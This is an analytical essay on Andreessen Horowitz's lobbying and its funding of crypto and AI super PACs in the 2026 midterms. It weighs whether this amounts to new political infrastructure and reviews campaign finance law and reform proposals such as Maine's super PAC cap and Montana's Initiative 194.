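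Researchers should also study obscure provisions, because a donor has a better chance of influencing a definition or an exemption that few voters will hear about. Senators knew that the Clarity Act would be closely watched, and many had other strong reasons to vote as they did. Comparing successive drafts of the RAISE Act with what each lobbyist asked for would show whose wording got into the law. Researchers would then need to check whether groups that made similar requests but had no super PAC did worse, to separate the effect of donations from that of lobbying.

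The midterm results offer a way to test whether fear of Fairshake has kept legislators quiet. Many of them will serve in both the old Congress and the new one. Their opinions of crypto probably did not change on 3 November, but their estimate of what Fairshake can do to them may have. If fear was holding them back, they should begin to support stricter rules, even when their party's leaders aren't asking them to. Brown is a particularly interesting case because he has now beaten the network that once claimed to have ended his career.

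## Is this a new political infrastructure?

Andreessen Horowitz's lobbyists will still be working in Washington when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and the super PACs it funds will still have money. Joe Scarborough may have had something like this in mind when he called AI and crypto donors "the new political infrastructure". To fit that description, the donors would need organisations that outlast an election and hold money between elections, and some influence on politics beyond campaigns. To be new, this infrastructure would also have to differ from what oil companies, labour unions and other interests built long ago.

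### Lobbyists and allied groups

The firm spent $950,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.7 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). The Revolving Door Project gives a total of $6.24 million for 2023 to 2025, which implies about $3.6 million in 2025, roughly double the 2024 figure. Spending then slowed a little, to $660,000 in the first quarter of 2026.

No other large venture firm spends nearly as much on Washington lobbying. In *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*, a TechCrunch article, Alamalhodaei (2025) found that by late August 2025 the firm had slightly outspent the National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade group. Sequoia Capital, one of its best-known rivals, had spent $120,000 and General Catalyst $500,000, according to The American Bazaar.

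Technology companies spend more on lobbying than Andreessen Horowitz does. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Eleven of the largest technology companies together spent more than $105 million in 2025, Sludge (2026) reported. At its early 2026 rate, Andreessen Horowitz would need about 44 years of federal lobbying to match what it and its founders gave in the midterm cycle.

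The firm's lobbying budget is a poor measure of its access, though. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) cites current and former aides who said that top White House officials and senior Republican congressional staff regularly call Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist, before anyone else outside government when they consider moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans. McCune worked for the House Financial Services Committee from 2019 to 2022, and for two other House committees before that, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)*. Anthropic spent more than twice as much on lobbying that quarter, so the firm's lobbying budget is unlikely to explain why officials called McCune first.

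The firm also lobbies in the states, where legislators have written most of the AI rules it dislikes. Since 2025 it has paid one California lobbying company $360,000 to work on bills on subjects including copyright, automated decisions and companion chatbots. It has also hired lobbyists in New York, Illinois and Texas. All these figures come from the Revolving Door Project, which is hostile to the firm but takes them from public disclosures.

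Several advocacy groups add to this work. The firm belongs to the American Innovators Network, founded in 2025, which lobbies against state AI rules and for a federal law that would override them. It is also a partner of Chamber of Progress, which lobbies Congress. Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, prepared a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign in the autumn of 2025. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the advertisements would promote the industry's legislative agenda, while the super PACs concentrated on elections.

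Other groups in the same field have no known financial tie to the firm. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit aligned with the Trump White House, pledged $100 million for the midterms, according to The Nation. The Cedar Innovation Foundation, a crypto dark money group founded in early 2023, has the same spokesman as Fairshake, Josh Vlasto. CNBC named Coinbase as one of the foundation's backers. Scarborough's phrase suggests a single structure, but much of this looks more like overlapping groups that hire the same people.

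Those shared staff may matter more than any formal tie, because they keep what they learned about running single-industry campaigns after an election, whatever happens to a particular committee. In January 2025 the firm hired Josh Arnold, a former executive at the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory and former aide to Senator Cynthia Lummis, a leading supporter of crypto. Targeted Victory's founder, Zac Moffatt, went on to lead Leading the Future with Vlasto. Transformer traced the AI campaign's tactics and personnel to the earlier crypto campaign.

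### Former partners in government

Sriram Krishnan was a general partner at the firm for four years before he became the senior White House policy adviser on AI. He left that post in June 2026. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said Krishnan would keep helping as an outside adviser. Scott Kupor, a managing partner at the firm for more than 16 years, runs the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that oversees the federal workforce. Peter Bowman-Davis, once an engineering fellow at the firm, was acting chief AI officer at the health department until he joined OpenAI in March 2026.

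Andreessen has had two unpaid roles himself. He called himself an "unpaid intern" at the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's project to cut federal agencies and staff, and in March 2026 Trump appointed him to the science council. The Revolving Door Project argues that the council lets members like Andreessen make the industry's case directly to the president, without lobbyists. But the council can only give advice, and presidents of both parties have appointed similar ones for decades.

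Krishnan's job bears most directly on the firm's interests. He was advising the White House on AI when Trump signed the December 2025 order against state AI rules. His role is another possible explanation, besides donations, for the firm's influence over the order. Kupor's agency manages hiring and benefits and has little to do with AI or crypto law.

These appointments show that the firm's reach extends well beyond campaigns. They are weak evidence of anything lasting, because a president can dismiss appointees, and a Democrat who took office in 2029 would probably replace every official named here. That president would, however, have no control over Fairshake's money.

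### The livestream

Andreessen Horowitz also funded "Monitoring the Situation", a 24-hour livestream on X, Musk's social network. Prominent X users react to headlines as they appear, and its promoters present it as Silicon Valley's answer to cable news. Axios' *Silicon Valley is building its own news-industrial complex* reported that Andreessen described the project as a tool for "sense-making" in a complex and erratic time. Sceptics mocked it as a well-funded stream of venture partners switching between browser tabs.

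A news channel could serve a political network by giving friendly candidates free attention. Axios did not report that anyone had used the livestream this way, and the livestream's audience already follows technology closely, so it would be a poor way to reach the voters who decide a House primary. OpenAI's arrangement with the technology talk show TBPN is more openly political. OpenAI bought TBPN, reportedly for hundreds of millions of dollars, and the show now reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's top political operative.

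Rich men with political aims have owned newspapers throughout US history. The livestream is a small and so far harmless example, and Scarborough's claim would be about as strong without it.

### Money that stays between elections

The super PACs are much better evidence. On 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election, Bloomberg's *VC Firm A16z Pledges $23 Million to Fairshake for 2026 Midterms* (2024) reported that the firm had promised more than $23 million to Fairshake and its affiliates. Other accounts date the gift to 6 November, the day after the election. The records show that the firm made the promise before the vote and the money arrived after it, so both dates are right.

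Follow the Crypto's *FairShake* lists three gifts from each founder up to the end of May 2024, totalling $22 million each. LittleSis' *Fairshake*, a page in a database of powerful people and organisations, lists four from each, totalling $33.5 million each, with the last on 6 November. The fourth gifts were therefore $11.5 million each, or $23 million together. Fairshake's post-election report, summarised in ProPublica's *Fairshake POST-GENERAL Filings*, covers the weeks up to 25 November and gives total receipts of $23,000,313, so all other receipts in that period came to $313.

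The filing also shows that Fairshake had $54.3 million in cash on 25 November. The founders' gift accounted for over two-fifths of that, and without it the committee would have finished the 2024 campaign with about $31 million.

The gift's timing also explains why sources disagree about how much the firm gave to crypto super PACs in the 2024 cycle. In the Brennan Center's *Money in Politics Roundup*, Massoglia (2025) reports $70 million, which includes the November gift, while the Revolving Door Project reports $47 million without it. Massoglia also counts $7 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, for a total of $77 million. The Times reported only $63 million for all the firm's giving in that cycle, so it must have left out the November gift, as its method required.

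An early 2026 tally in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* (White, 2026) put the firm's crypto giving at roughly $25 million, down from about $47 million, but it seems to have left the November gift out of both cycles. If that gift is counted towards the midterms, the firm's crypto giving was almost exactly the same in both cycles.

The founders pledged $23 million for the 2026 midterms before they knew who would win the presidency or control Congress in 2024. They had endorsed Trump, but the pledge did not depend on his winning. This suggests they were funding an institution, and it is the best single piece of evidence for Scarborough's phrase.

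Fairshake went on collecting money during 2025, when there were no regular federal elections.

| Date | Cash in hand | Committees covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 November 2024 | $54.3 million | Fairshake's lead committee |
| October 2025 | $141 million | Fairshake |
| Start of 2026 | $193 million | Fairshake |
| End of March 2026 | $170.4 million | Fairshake and its affiliates |
| After the November 2026 election | up to about $90 million | All crypto super PACs |

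White counts $64 million of the January 2026 total as carried over from 2024 fundraising and $129 million as new. The last row comes from Grigera Naón, who reported that crypto super PACs had spent more than $170 million of the roughly $260 million they had available. Leading the Future also finished the cycle with just over $20 million left, so the two industries' committees may have around $110 million for 2028 before any new donations.

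A permanent reserve also lets a network act before its opponents are ready. In 2025 crypto super PACs spent $1.67 million supporting Randy Fine, a Republican in a special election for a US House seat in Florida. This was nearly half of all independent expenditures in the race. They spent another $1 million supporting James Walkinshaw in a Democratic primary in Virginia. Both men won. White notes that Fine then voted for the industry's two main bills, although almost any Republican from that district would have done the same.

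The reserve depends on very few donors. By White's count, Coinbase gave $56 million of Fairshake's new money, Ripple $48 million and Andreessen Horowitz $24 million, which leaves about $1 million from everybody else. Leading the Future relies on a similarly small group. If two or three donors stopped giving, either network could shrink to almost nothing within one cycle. The Winklevoss twins and the crypto exchange Kraken gave to Fairshake in 2024 but moved to a pro-Trump rival for the midterms. Fairshake could absorb the loss because its three main donors stayed.

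### Oil companies, unions, the Kochs and AIPAC

The technology industry was not the first to hold political money for later elections. In January 2022 George Soros put $125 million into a super PAC and called it a "long-term investment" that would support work beyond that year's midterms, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. MAGA Inc. raised $200 million in the eight months after Trump's re-election, Massoglia reported, even though the Constitution bars him from running again.

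Lasting organisations are older still, with the oil industry's main trade association dating from 1919. The oil and drug industries, which the Campaign Legal Center compares with the AI donors, usually spread their lobbying and election spending across many companies and trade associations. Andreessen Horowitz, by contrast, is a single investor that lobbies more than its own industry's association and supplies a large part of the money for two super PAC networks.

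In 1943, labour unions founded what many historians call the first political action committee. Unions collect monthly dues and have members who can knock on doors, attend meetings and vote, while Fairshake has money and consultants. A legislator who angers a union may lose thousands of votes in the district even if the union buys no advertising, but few voters would notice if their representative angered a venture capital firm.

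The network built by the brothers Charles and David Koch came closer to what Scarborough described. Charles Koch helped found the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, in the 1970s. Americans for Prosperity, which the brothers backed from its start in 2004, employs organisers in many states who work between elections as well as during them. For the 2016 elections the Kochs and their fellow donors set a budget of $889 million, including policy work, which is more than seven times what Andreessen Horowitz gave for the midterms. The firm's operation has far fewer local staff than the Kochs' and relies much more on advertising.

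The firm's methods most closely resemble AIPAC's. The Nation (2026) compared the AI networks' uninformative committee names and off-topic advertisements with AIPAC's. AIPAC had lobbied for decades before it began spending heavily on campaigns in 2022, only a year or two before the crypto industry did.

Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* contrasts AIPAC with most interest groups, which gave to incumbents who were sure to win, and to both candidates in close races, hoping that the winner would take their calls. AIPAC would fund a legislator's opponent instead. It also had many fairly wealthy and very committed supporters, who could each give up to the legal limit directly to a candidate. Crypto donors copied the threat of funding opponents, with more money but without those supporters. This makes their network quicker to build than AIPAC's and probably easier to lose.

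### The largest midterm donors since 2010

Brunet found for the Brennan Center that crypto has surged among the 40 largest midterm donors while labour has disappeared. That finding and the Times's August list, which the newspaper took as a sign of the technology industry's rising power, both fit Scarborough's account of a change in who pays for politics.

Labour may have disappeared from the top 40 donors mostly because others gave so much more. A donor can drop off that list without giving any less. Tom Steyer, a hedge fund founder who backed Democrats, was the largest donor to the 2014 midterms as of early October, at $20.5 million, according to Fortune (2014). By late August 2026, the 20 largest donors had given an average of $60 million each. A union that gave $20 million in both years would have nearly matched the largest donor in 2014 but given only a third of the top-20 average in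 2026.

In *$1.4 billion in dark money*, Legum (2026) found that the ten largest known donors gave over $1 billion for the 2026 midterms, compared with $352 million from the top ten in 2018. Musk gave $436 million of the 2026 total, but the other nine together still gave more than the whole top ten did in 2018. Money from nonprofits with secret donors reached $1.4 billion, more than six times the 2018 amount.

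Corporate money has changed even more abruptly. By the end of March, corporations had given $517 million for these midterms, almost a third of the $1.58 billion they had spent on federal elections since 2010, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*. By 29 October the total had reached $737 million, according to Public Citizen's *Corporations Pour Record-Smashing $737 Million Into 2026 Midterms* (2026). If the two counts used the same method, about two-fifths of all corporate election money since *Citizens United* came in this one cycle. Large companies have had the right to spend like this since that 2010 ruling, but for most of that time they mostly chose not to.

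But political giving was already very unequal in 2010. Fortune cited a Center for Responsive Politics finding that the top 0.26 percent of donors supplied 68 percent of individual contributions that year. The firm's total is not unprecedented either, since Soros gave $128 million in the 2022 midterms, slightly more than Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave in 2026. However, a donor with a commercial interest in a few particular laws is now giving on a scale previously seen only among people who wanted one party to win.

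### Ordinary interest-group politics with more money

One could argue that none of this is unusual. The American Prospect (2026), which is critical of the AI industry, remarked that "practically every industry in history" has opposed regulation unless it could write the rules itself. Crypto and AI companies became rich, faced new laws and hired lobbyists, as railways, banks and drug companies had done before them. Others were spending more too. Legum found that super PACs and similar committees spent $7.4 billion in this cycle, five times as much as in 2018.

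White replies that crypto differs from other industries in how systematically it uses the freedom that *Citizens United* gave it. She says the industry identifies the legislators who control its regulation, rewards those who help and funds challengers to those who don't. She says it also courts the president through his family's businesses and publishes research to persuade candidates that voters agree with it. Each of these steps has precedents, and AIPAC was systematically rewarding and punishing politicians before Fairshake existed.

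A better reply is that donors have easily copied the method. After crypto, the firm used the same design for AI. Sports-betting companies and the AI industry's opponents have since adopted versions of it. A union or AIPAC needs years to gather members, but a few investors with a consultant and $50 million can set up a network like Leading the Future in months. Any industry that expects trouble from Congress can now do the same, which was much less obvious before 2024.

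That makes "infrastructure" a fair word for the super PACs and the people who run them, although "the new political infrastructure" is too grand. The parties' own committees, MAGA Inc. and partisan billionaires still raise far more. The networks also have not yet shown that they can survive failure. Fairshake's donors renewed their support in 2024 during a campaign that turned out to be very successful. White found that in 2026 most of the two industries' money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Another $23 million from Andreessen and Horowitz after such losses would be stronger evidence of a permanent institution than their gift in November 2024.

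## Should the law allow spending on this scale?

Federal law would let Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz give Fairshake another $23 million for 2028, although neither may give a candidate more than a few thousand dollars. The difference comes from three court rulings. Defenders of the rulings regard unlimited spending as free speech, while critics think the courts have defined corruption too narrowly.

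### From Buckley to the super PAC

After the Watergate scandal, Congress capped both gifts to candidates and spending on elections. Someone acting alone could spend only $1,000 a year for or against a particular federal candidate. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the caps on gifts but struck down the caps on spending for violating the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

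The justices thought a cap on gifts helped stop donors from trading money for favours and restricted speech only slightly, since a donor shows support by giving any amount. They thought a cap on spending restricted speech directly, because almost every way of reaching a large audience costs money. They also saw less danger in independent spending, because a candidate who has no control over an advertisement may find it useless or even harmful, and so has less reason to repay the buyer. The justices refused to let the government restrict some people's speech to make everyone's influence more equal.

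*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) was about corporate spending on elections. Federal law barred corporations and unions from using their own funds to advertise for or against federal candidates. During the 2008 primaries, a conservative nonprofit called Citizens United wanted to offer cable television viewers a film attacking Hillary Clinton. By five votes to four, the Court held that the government could not ban independent spending just because the speaker was a corporation. The majority also laid down a general rule that independent spending does not cause corruption or the appearance of it.

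Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington applied that rule to gifts. The group in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* wanted to pool individuals' money for independent advertisements, but the law capped gifts to a political committee at $5,000 a year. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, gifts to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt either. Preventing corruption was the only accepted reason for the cap, so they struck it down. The FEC soon let companies give on the same terms. Other courts followed, and the Supreme Court never reviewed the decision (Bangor Daily News, 2025).

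Andreessen and Horowitz together gave Leading the Future and its affiliates $50 million over the two-year cycle, compared with the $20,000 they could have given under the old cap.

| What a donor does | Federal rule in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Gives to a candidate | Up to $3,500 per election from a person, nothing from a company |
| Buys advertisements independently | No limit for a person (*Buckley*) or a company (*Citizens United*) |
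| Gives to a super PAC | No limit (*SpeechNow*) |
| Pays an official for a vote in Congress | A crime |
| Pays a citizen to vote | A crime |

### Why "buying elections" is not an accusation of bribery

Bribery requires a corrupt exchange, in which someone offers an official something of value for an official act. When the payment is a campaign donation, prosecutors generally have to show an explicit bargain. Money given to an outside group can still be a bribe. In 2023 a jury convicted Larry Householder, a former speaker of the Ohio House, over about $60 million that an electricity company gave to a nonprofit he secretly controlled. In return, he pushed through a law to rescue two nuclear plants.

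None of the evidence about Andreessen Horowitz shows a bargain like that. A donor breaks no law by spending $10 million to help a senator who already agrees with them, in the hope that the senator will stay grateful. It is also generally legal for a donor to warn that opponents of a bill will face a well-funded challenger, since unions and ordinary voters make similar threats. Scarborough's charge is therefore moral and political, and it could be fair even though the donors obeyed every rule.

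### An exchange, or dependence on donors?

The *Citizens United* majority defined corruption as the exchange of money for official acts. It did not count influence or access, because politicians are supposed to respond to their supporters. If it were corrupt for a politician to be grateful for help, a union's volunteers and a newspaper's endorsement would be suspect too. With a narrow definition, people also know in advance what they may do, and it is harder for members of Congress to treat criticism of themselves as corruption.

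Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and a leading critic of super PACs, defines corruption more broadly. He argues that the framers of the Constitution wanted Congress to depend on the people alone, so Congress is corrupt if candidates must first satisfy a small group of funders, even if every member is honest. Equal Citizens (2026), the campaign group he founded, argued in a court brief that the framers would have accepted limits on donations to super PACs. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *Citizens United*, wrote that selling access differs from selling a vote only in degree.

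Whether the evidence about the firm shows corruption depends on which definition is used. In the experiment, congressional offices offered donors meetings with more senior officials, which is corruption under Lessig's definition but not under the Court's. The two definitions also differ on a legislator who keeps quiet about crypto for fear of Fairshake, which only Lessig's counts as corruption.

Lessig's definition makes it hard to tell bad dependence from the ordinary kind. Alex Bores relied on Public First's donors in Manhattan, and Nida Allam had the backing of Justice Democrats. Lessig could reply that the problem is how few the funders are and how little they resemble the public, a description that fits Leading the Future well. But that reply is close to the equal-influence argument the Court rejected in 1976. The Campaign Legal Center makes that argument more openly, saying the current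 rules have turned American democracy into a plutocracy.

The Court's definition has a different weakness, because it relies on the claim that independent spending is worth too little to a candidate for the candidate to grant a favour in return. That may have been a reasonable guess in 1976, but it is much harder to believe of the roughly $56 million that Fairshake spent to benefit one candidate in Ohio's Senate race.

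### Is a limit on spending a limit on speech?

Alex Titcomb runs Dinner Table Action, a conservative committee in Maine that sued over the state's cap on donations to super PACs. He told The Maine Wire (2025) that people have a fundamental right "to join together and speak about elections". His lawyer complained that the cap silenced independent voices while party bosses could still raise unlimited money. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, took the same side.

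Limiting spending can limit speech, even if money is property, as critics often reply. A law capping a newspaper's spending on reporters would make the press less free, and a $5,000 cap on Defend American Jobs would have kept its advertisements for Barry Moore off Alabama television. Critics have a better reply, which is that the limit applies to every viewpoint equally, as when the chair of a public meeting gives each speaker five minutes.

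But the chair of a meeting is not usually competing with the speakers, while the members of Congress who would write any spending limit have an interest in keeping it too low for challengers to become known. The critics' case is stronger if they concede that spending limits restrict speech and argue that the restriction is justified because it prevents a few donors from dominating a debate. American law already accepts some restrictions on political speech, including the cap on contributions to candidates.

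### Disclosure and coordination

The Campaign Legal Center proposes fuller disclosure, rules that make outside spending truly independent of candidates and parties, and an end to the legal framework that permits unlimited spending. The first two changes are possible under current rulings.

Better disclosure would have revealed little about the $115.5 million, which the Times could add up because it was already public. It might have revealed who funds Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit. Issue One, a cross-party reform group, calls for political advertisers to name their donors before election day and for digital ads to follow the same rules as television ads in its statement *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*.

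The bigger change would be to the advertisements themselves. If they had been required to name the original source of their money, Manhattan voters would have seen the names of Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans instead of "Think Big". In 2022, Arizona voters approved a law that requires money in state campaigns to be traced back to its source. Most voters in one poll said help from an AI super PAC would count against a candidate, so naming the donors might have made the attacks on Bores less effective.

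Eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* supported disclosure, so this remedy has the best chance in court, though it could still fail. Maine's super PAC law also requires committees to report the total each contributor has given. Opponents challenged that rule too, and Equal Citizens had to argue on appeal that it was neither too broad nor too narrow.

Stricter coordination rules would have changed less for the two industry networks. Think Big did not need to talk to any of Bores's rivals to attack him. The rules could matter more for MAGA Inc. Daniel Weiner of the Brennan Center called its separation from Trump a legal fiction. If the law had treated a committee that close to a politician as part of the politician's campaign, the firm and its founders could have given it only thousands of dollars instead of $12 million.

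On 30 June 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its candidates. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for a majority of six, and Justice Elena Kagan dissented (Lucas, *SCOTUS Clears Way for Coordination With Candidates, Parties in Fundraising*, 2026). The Court had upheld the limits in 2001 as a way to stop donors from using parties to get around the caps on gifts to candidates. The majority overruled that decision and found the limits disproportionate to the problem (Akin Gump, *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*). Lawyers for the Democratic Party had defended the limits, warning that the potential for corruption was "obvious" (OPB, *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending*, 2026).

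The ruling left the caps on gifts to parties in place and did not affect companies' gifts to outside groups, according to the law firm Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). A donor who wants to give $50 million therefore still needs a super PAC. Covington expects the ruling to shift power towards the national parties, which might help them defend members against attacks from a single-industry network. That would help little in primaries, where parties often stay neutral and the AI networks did most of their spending.

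### A regulator without enough members

Nobody could enforce the existing coordination rules during most of the campaign. The FEC has six seats and needs four votes for most important decisions. It lost its quorum in spring 2025 after two Republican commissioners resigned and Trump fired a Democrat. A third Republican left later that year, leaving two Democrats. Without a quorum, the commissioners have been unable to open investigations, approve penalties or issue advisory opinions. Staff still published the filings, which are the source of every figure for the firm.

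The Federal Election Commission had more than 300 enforcement cases waiting by December 2026, and about a third were close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The Senate was due to vote on 7 December on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. If confirmed, they would bring the commission to four members, two from each party. Core decisions generally need four votes, according to Perkins Coie's *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum*, so any one commissioner could block them.

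Woodson appears to have helped write the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief against Maine's cap. The Chamber's page on the case, *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider*, lists an Andrew G. Woodson among the lawyers who wrote it. Lawyers argue for their clients, so this is only weak evidence of his own opinion of super PACs.

### Maine's cap on super PAC gifts

A cap on gifts to super PACs would have changed the firm's spending more than any other remedy short of a constitutional amendment. In November 2024 a record number of Maine voters approved one, limiting gifts for independent spending on state and local races to $5,000 a year per committee. A federal court blocked the law in July 2025, holding that *Citizens United* ruled out such caps. According to The Maine Wire (2025), the challengers had argued that every federal appeals court to decide the issue had rejected such limits.

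Lessig's side says courts can uphold the cap without overturning *Citizens United*. Equal Citizens (2025) argued that the Supreme Court has long accepted limits on contributions as a way to prevent bargains between donors and politicians. A politician could ask a donor to give $1 million to a friendly super PAC in return for a favour. The bargain would be complete once the donor paid, even if the super PAC then spent the money independently.

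This is a good objection to *SpeechNow*, but it also applies to direct spending, which is further than Lessig's side wants to go. The politician could also ask the donor to buy $1 million of advertisements directly. If the risk of such a request justifies limiting the gift, it would seem to justify limiting the direct spending too, which *Buckley* and *Citizens United* forbid. Lessig could answer that the practical risk is greater with super PACs, because giving to an existing one is much easier than running an advertising campaign.

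The federal appeals court in Boston heard the case on 29 July 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*) and had announced no decision by early December. Days after the hearing, Lessig (2026, *If not now, when?*) recalled how judges had repeated the reasoning of *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 ruling that upheld racial segregation, as though it were a law of logic. The comparison is heated, but because the courts all apply one sentence from *Citizens United*, their agreement is weaker support for *SpeechNow* than their number suggests.

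The Maine Policy Institute pointed out that if Maine wins, appeals courts will disagree and the Supreme Court may have to step in. The federal $5,000 cap is still in the statute, so a Supreme Court ruling for Maine could bring it back without a new law. After *NRSC*, however, Lessig seems unlikely to win five votes.

Even a revived cap would leave *Buckley* in place, so Andreessen could still spend $50 million of his own money on advertisements, as long as he acted alone and put his name on them. Voters could then at least see who was paying. The cap would also make it harder for a few rich people to share consultants, committees and a reputation, which is most of what makes Fairshake powerful.

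### Montana's limit on corporate powers

Voters in four states considered campaign finance measures in November 2026. Montana's Initiative 194 went furthest, and about 65 percent of voters approved it. It treats corporations as creations of the state and leaves political spending out of the powers the state grants them. It does not mention a right to speak. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, whose paper helped inspire the measure, said no case had ever required a state to give companies "the capacity to spend in politics" (Buchanan, 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*).

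The theory is clever but unlikely to succeed. The *Citizens United* majority wrote that a state cannot make companies give up free speech in exchange for the advantages of incorporation. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down Montana's earlier ban on corporate election spending without hearing oral argument. Federal law also generally overrides state rules on money in federal races.

The Montana Republican Party's central committee and several conservative groups sued on election night, before the Associated Press had called the result. The state's attorney general will not defend the measure in court (Ambarian, 2026, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*), so its backers have asked to do so themselves. The measure takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a judge blocks it. Hawaii passed a similar law in May and is defending it in court.

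The measure might not have stopped Leading the Future from spending $590,000 to support Aaron Flint in Montana. Its campaigners said that only real people could spend money on the state's elections, but the ballot summary reproduced in *Dark money ballot initiative receives Montanans’ support* (Bolton, 2026) exempts both individuals and political committees. The firm could not have given, but its founders could have given their own money. Move to Amend, which campaigns for a constitutional amendment, supports the measure but warns that rich individuals might give more to replace the missing corporate money.

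### Public money, an amendment or a refusal

Public funding would not limit the firm, but it could help the candidates it opposes. A bill that passed the House in 2021 and died in the Senate would have matched gifts of up to $200 to congressional candidates six to one. A candidate with 5,000 donors giving $200 each would have had $7 million, not far below the $8.2 million that Think Big spent against Bores. Public funding also best addresses the complaint that big donors decide who can afford to run. But in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona scheme that gave candidates extra public money when the other side outspent them, so a candidate under attack could not get more than anyone else.

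A constitutional amendment is the only sure way around the rulings, and Public Citizen is collecting signatures to overturn *Citizens United*. An amendment that dealt only with corporations would not affect Andreessen and Horowitz's right to spend as individuals, which dates from *Buckley*. To cover them, an amendment would also have to let Congress limit spending by individuals.

Such an amendment would need an exception for the press, because otherwise Congress could restrict programmes like "Morning Joe". Rich donors could use that exception too, and the firm already funds a livestream. The political obstacle is larger, because an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. In 2014 a proposal to allow spending limits won 54 votes in the Senate, too few even to end debate.

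Candidates can act without waiting for Congress or the courts. At least 100 members of the next Congress have promised to refuse money from corporate PACs, according to TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026). But that promise covers small, capped gifts from company committees, not crypto or AI money as such, and a candidate cannot refuse an advertisement that a super PAC has bought independently. If both parties' committees refused the firm's gifts, they would turn down only a small part of its $115.5 million.

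In the 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren discouraged outside spending by agreeing that whoever benefited from an outside group's advertisement would give half its cost to a charity the opponent chose. Most groups stayed off the air. Under the same deal in Ohio in 2026, Jon Husted would have owed about $28 million for Fairshake's help, and in Manhattan it would have been unclear which of Bores's four rivals should pay for the attacks on him. A candidate who expects to gain from the money has little reason to sign unless refusing would lose more votes than the advertisements would win.
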